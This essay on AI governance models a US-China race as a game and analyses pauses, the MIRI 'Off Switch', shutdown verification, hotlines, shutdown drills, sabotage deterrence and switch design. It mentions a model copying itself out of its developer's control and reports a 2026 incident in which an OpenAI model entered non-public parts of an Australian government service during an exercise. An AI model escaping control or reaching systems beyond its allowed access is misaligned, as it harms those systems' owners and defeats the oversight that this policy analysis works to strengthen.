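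Suppose, for illustration, that two states each run one frontier system, and that each running system carries an independent 10% risk of a catastrophe that would make *each* state lose 100 units. If only one state shuts down its system, it gives its rival an advantage, so it loses L and the rival gains L.

If both states run their systems, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Assuming a second catastrophe would add no damage, each state's expected loss is 19. The table shows one state's expected loss in all four situations.

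| | The rival stops | The rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 0 | 10 + L |
| This state runs | 10 − L | 19 |

If the rival runs, stopping is cheaper when 10 + L is less than 19, so when L is below 9. If the rival stops, stopping is cheaper when 10 − L is more than 0, so when L is below 10. The best choice therefore depends on L:

- **L below 9:** stopping is better whatever the rival does.
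- **L above 10:** running is better whatever the rival does.
- **L between 9 and 10:** each state should stop only if the other does.

If L is 30, a state whose rival keeps running loses 40 if it stops and 19 if it runs. If the rival stops, running brings an expected gain of 20. Both states therefore run and lose 19 each, although they would lose nothing if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even when nobody has captured the off-switch and its holders can all be reached and agree with one another. They keep the system running because that is better for their own country whatever the rival does.

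When L is between 9 and 10, trust in its rival is enough for a state to stop. It should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is greater than L − 9. It needs to be more than 50% sure when L is 9.5, and more than 90% sure when L is 9.9.

This range is narrow because the risk is low. If each system has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that does damage C, the two thresholds are p(1 − p)C and pC. Raising the risk from 10% to 50% moves them from 9 and 10 to 25 and 50. An L of 30 would then put the states in the middle range, where each would stop if it trusted the other to do so. At a risk of 1%, the thresholds are 0.99 and 1, and almost any advantage would justify running a system. Two governments that agreed about the advantage could still disagree about stopping if one thought the technology was more dangerous.

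The example also assumes that the two systems fail independently. If the rival had stolen its model, both might have the same flaw. In the extreme case where one catastrophe always comes with the other, each state would lose 10 instead of 19 if both systems ran. A state that stopped alone would still lose 10, plus L, so neither would want to stop first, however small L was.

### How much a pause gives away

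In practice L depends on what a state stops and for how long. In a rare example, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

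The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, each day of delay would postpone those capabilities by only an hour or two, mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue.

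The estimate suggests that a treaty freezing only large training runs for a few weeks would do little to slow dangerous AI. It also suggests that a state could briefly delay one training run, for example to protect its weights better, without losing much of its lead. But it is of little help in predicting what would happen if a state switched off a system that was already helping with research or defending its networks. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from observing a race between governments, and it cannot show how Beijing would respond to an American pause.

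Restricting the use of finished models would have more effect than delaying training. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland expects this to postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A state that adopted the rule alone would gain more time for safety work than a training delay would provide, but would also give its rival a larger advantage.

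Amodei believes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. This plan could work if a one-sided pause persuades China to join, but the United States would give up part of its lead before it knew whether China would.

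### An agreed halt

The most ambitious answer is for states to stop together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for a global "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt all dangerous AI development and use, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher think AI will probably cause human extinction on its present course, and they want an eventual halt. But they first ask governments to build the means to halt before agreeing on whether to do so, which people who doubt the extinction risk could also support.

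A halt would require finding dangerous systems and projects quickly, then ensuring that nobody started new ones. Barnett and Scher divide a halt into stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as a model that had copied itself out of its developer's control. They would then pause dangerous work for months or years while they negotiated something more durable, and finally adopt a moratorium lasting until researchers could justify resuming the work. The switch could also have levels that differ in how long the halt lasts and which activities it covers.

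Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might order a halt. The US government could probably act fastest, but its orders would bind few people in China. The Security Council has wider legal authority, but the United States and China could each veto a halt. A coalition would avoid the veto and could begin with willing countries, though it would achieve little if the state with the leading system stayed out. Barnett and Scher leave open who should have control and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. They also ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so even within the United States.

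Barnett and Scher's precedents are partly encouraging. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons. But Barnett and Scher concede that such technologies often had modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful before it has to stop. The biological weapons treaty also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

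When L is 30, a treaty has to cancel the expected gain of 20 from running alone to make cheating unattractive. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 40. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 200, which is twice the harm of the catastrophe itself. It is hard to imagine sanctions that would hurt a major power that much.

Repeating the choice could help too. Suppose that the states decide again every six months, with the same costs and an L of 30, and that once one cheats, both run from then on. A state that cheats gains 20 immediately but loses 19 in every later round. Cheating therefore leaves it no better off if it expects at least a 51% chance of another round after each one. States lose that reassurance if cheating once could win a decisive military advantage, because there might be no next round in which to punish the cheater.

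Some critics worry that an authority able to halt AI everywhere could become oppressive. Barnett and Scher reply that a treaty with the same duties for everyone is less dangerous than one country using a lead in AI to impose a halt on the rest. In their comparison of possible futures, they still rate the risk of locking in a bad political order as medium under an agreed halt and high under an American national project.

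The AI Futures Project has also proposed a slowdown that would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would require more openness from AI companies and spread power among more companies and countries. A slowdown would let states keep more of AI's benefits than a shutdown would, but inspectors would have to measure how fast AI development was going, which is harder than checking that a machine is off.

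### Checking that a stopped system has stopped

The shutdown of a large data centre is the easiest thing for a rival to verify. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts turns nearly all of that power into heat, so a shutdown would be detectable at its cooling equipment and substation. Inspectors could confirm it by metering the power lines and generators. They would not need to look at the chips, which matters to a government that keeps military secrets there.

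A partial halt would be harder to check. Barnett and Scher point out that the machines needed for dangerous AI have many other uses, and that dangerous work may be hard to tell from harmless work. If a country kept a data centre open for weather forecasting, inspectors could not tell from its power use whether the machines were also running a banned model. They would need to see what the chips were doing. States might therefore have to choose between a complete shutdown, which others can easily verify, and a partial one, which is less disruptive but harder to verify.

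Random visits would catch some cheating. Suppose a country declares 1,000 data centres and secretly runs a banned system in ten of them. Inspectors who visit 50 at random have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. After four rounds, each with a new random sample, the chance is about 87%. With an L of 30, the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from just over 50 after one round to about 23 after four. These figures assume that the country has declared all its data centres and that staff cannot move the system before the inspectors arrive.

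Governments can leave hidden sites off any list, and satellites might miss small ones, but inspectors do not have to find every chip. In the example, a state whose rival has stopped has no reason to run a system secretly for a gain of less than 10, even if it would never be caught, because its own system might cause a catastrophe. If a small hidden site gave only a small advantage, inspectors could concentrate on large sites. However, a small system might still be capable enough to transform a war, or its owners might think it much safer than it was.

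Staff may also be able to reload the weights soon after a successful inspection. Meters and tamper-evident seals left in place would help. It would be even better to know how long each country needs to restart its system, and to have the other side's sensors raise an alarm well within that time.

### Hotlines and rehearsals

A joint stop also requires one side to call the other. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share testing methods, according to The Straits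 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Just before the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

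In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had to decide whether American intelligence had sent it. A call within the hour, with enough technical detail to trace and block the model, might have prevented retaliation.

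Officials would have reasons not to make that call. By admitting that a system has escaped, they would reveal to a rival that their country is vulnerable and may soon have to switch the system off. The rival might also suspect a trick to make it stop its own system. To make such calls more routine, the two governments could agree on a list of incidents that always require a call, much as air forces report certain accidents even when nobody was hurt. The first message could be a short form naming the system involved and stating what it had done, what its operators had stopped and what they wanted the other side to do.

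Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement limits how the two states may use their systems. Each can still run as many frontier systems as it likes, and neither gained a way to make the other shut its systems down.

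*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, recommends that countries rehearse shutting down advanced AI together. A leader with evidence that a class of systems was catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders, and all of them would shut such systems down. To keep the arrangement working, every advanced AI service would go off for five minutes every six months, and countries that refused would face penalties. ControlAI's model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour.

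Ten minutes of downtime a year is worth it to find out that a phone number is wrong or that a data centre fails to carry out the order. Each side would also learn how long the other takes to stop and restart. To protect the electricity grid, operators would do better to idle the chips in stages than to cut the power all at once. Military systems would need their own schedule, preferably secret, because an enemy could otherwise attack during the five minutes when they were off.

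A drill cannot prove that a country would stop in a real crisis, when stopping might mean losing a war. In the two-state example, calls and drills help most when L is between 9 and 10 and each state only needs to trust the other. If L is 30, even a perfect telephone line would not change either state's best choice.

### Sabotage as an off-switch

If states cannot agree to stop, each can threaten to stop the other by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world with AI would sabotage the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack on a training run or, in the extreme, a missile strike on a data centre. Each state would in effect hold an off-switch for its rival's AI without anyone having authorised it.

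Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's AI project threatens other states whether it fails or succeeds. A rival that loses control of its system endangers everyone, and one that keeps control may gain enough power to dictate to everyone else. Other states would therefore have a strong motive to interfere, and they think large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They conclude that something like MAIM already exists, and that a state that expects sabotage will not try for dominance.

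In the two-state example with an L of 30, suppose one state runs its system alone and its rival tries to sabotage the system before it can do any harm or good. Suppose also that the owner loses 20 if the attack succeeds. Running alone then stops being worthwhile once sabotage has more than a 50% chance of success. But the rival also has to be willing to attack. It would lose 40 if the system ran, so an attack with a 50% chance of success reduces its expected loss by 20. If it expected to lose more than that from retaliation, it would do better to leave the system alone, and the owner might guess this.

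Barnett and Scher doubt that MAIM would stay stable. States would need to see each other's projects clearly and be able to sabotage them reliably before any project gained a decisive lead. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments spy on the project and damage it. State-run projects would probably make that balance harder to achieve, since moving a system to a guarded, air-gapped military base is meant to keep foreign governments out.

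Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They describe MAIM as "potentially stable" and say that keeping it stable could require states to tell each other clearly which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and make them more transparent to outsiders. Distance from cities would limit deaths in an attack, and clear warnings would make a surprise less likely. But a government that fears an attack has a reason to hide its most important site. Barnett and Scher observe that getting enough visibility and capacity for sabotage might take so much cooperation that the result would resemble their Off Switch. Two governments that could agree to open their data centres to each other might find it easier to agree on inspections without threatening missile strikes.

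Sabotage is also a crude way to stop a system. Bombing a data centre may end a training run, but it does not stop a finished model that has copies elsewhere. If the attack was a mistake, the owner cannot simply restart the machines, and may retaliate before learning of the mistake. Because any rival could attack alone, mistaken attacks would become more likely as the number of rivals grew.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under MAIM as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as high for an American national project that races ahead. The threat of sabotage may therefore be better than an unrestrained race, particularly while projects are large and easy to see, but it is a poor substitute for an off-switch whose holders can examine evidence and reverse a mistake.

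### One switch or several

Two states that agreed to stop together could connect both systems to a common switch or keep separate ones. ControlAI's plan uses separate switches, with each leader shutting down the systems in their own country. A common switch might be a keep-alive signal that a joint control centre sends to the chips in both countries.

Suppose any switch has a 5% chance of failing when the states need it. A common switch then leaves both systems running 5% of the time. Separate switches leave both running only 0.25% of the time, but leave exactly one running 9.5% of the time. Using the 10% and 19% risks from the earlier example, each state's expected loss from a catastrophe is about 0.95 with a common switch and 1.00 with separate ones, so on these figures the two arrangements are almost equally safe.

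Separate switches and a common switch differ in who gains from a failure. If one of two separate switches fails, its owner gains an amount L and the other state loses the same amount, so the loser may suspect that the failure was deliberate. A common switch stops both states' systems or neither, so cheating would require a secret way round it. That makes a common switch attractive when the states distrust each other and L is large. But anyone who broke into the control centre could disable both countries' systems at once, which would appeal to a third country with its own system. Each government would also have to allow a mechanism it did not fully control into its military data centres.

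Separate switches are probably more realistic for rivals, provided each can see the other's system shut down. They could stop in short steps, with each side pausing part of its system and waiting to see the other do the same before going further. Short steps reduce what a side could gain by cheating in any one step. Each step also averts less danger, so the temptation to cheat remains, but each side would find out early whether the other was keeping its word.

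A single government with several frontier systems has the same choice without the rivalry. If it has four systems on one switch, a forged order can shut them all down, including the backup. With four separate switches, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, there is about a 19% chance that at least one system stays on when all four must stop. Staff may also not know which system is at fault, especially if an agent has moved from one to another. The government could keep a separate switch for each system, let one officer use any of them, and require a second officer for an order that stops all four.
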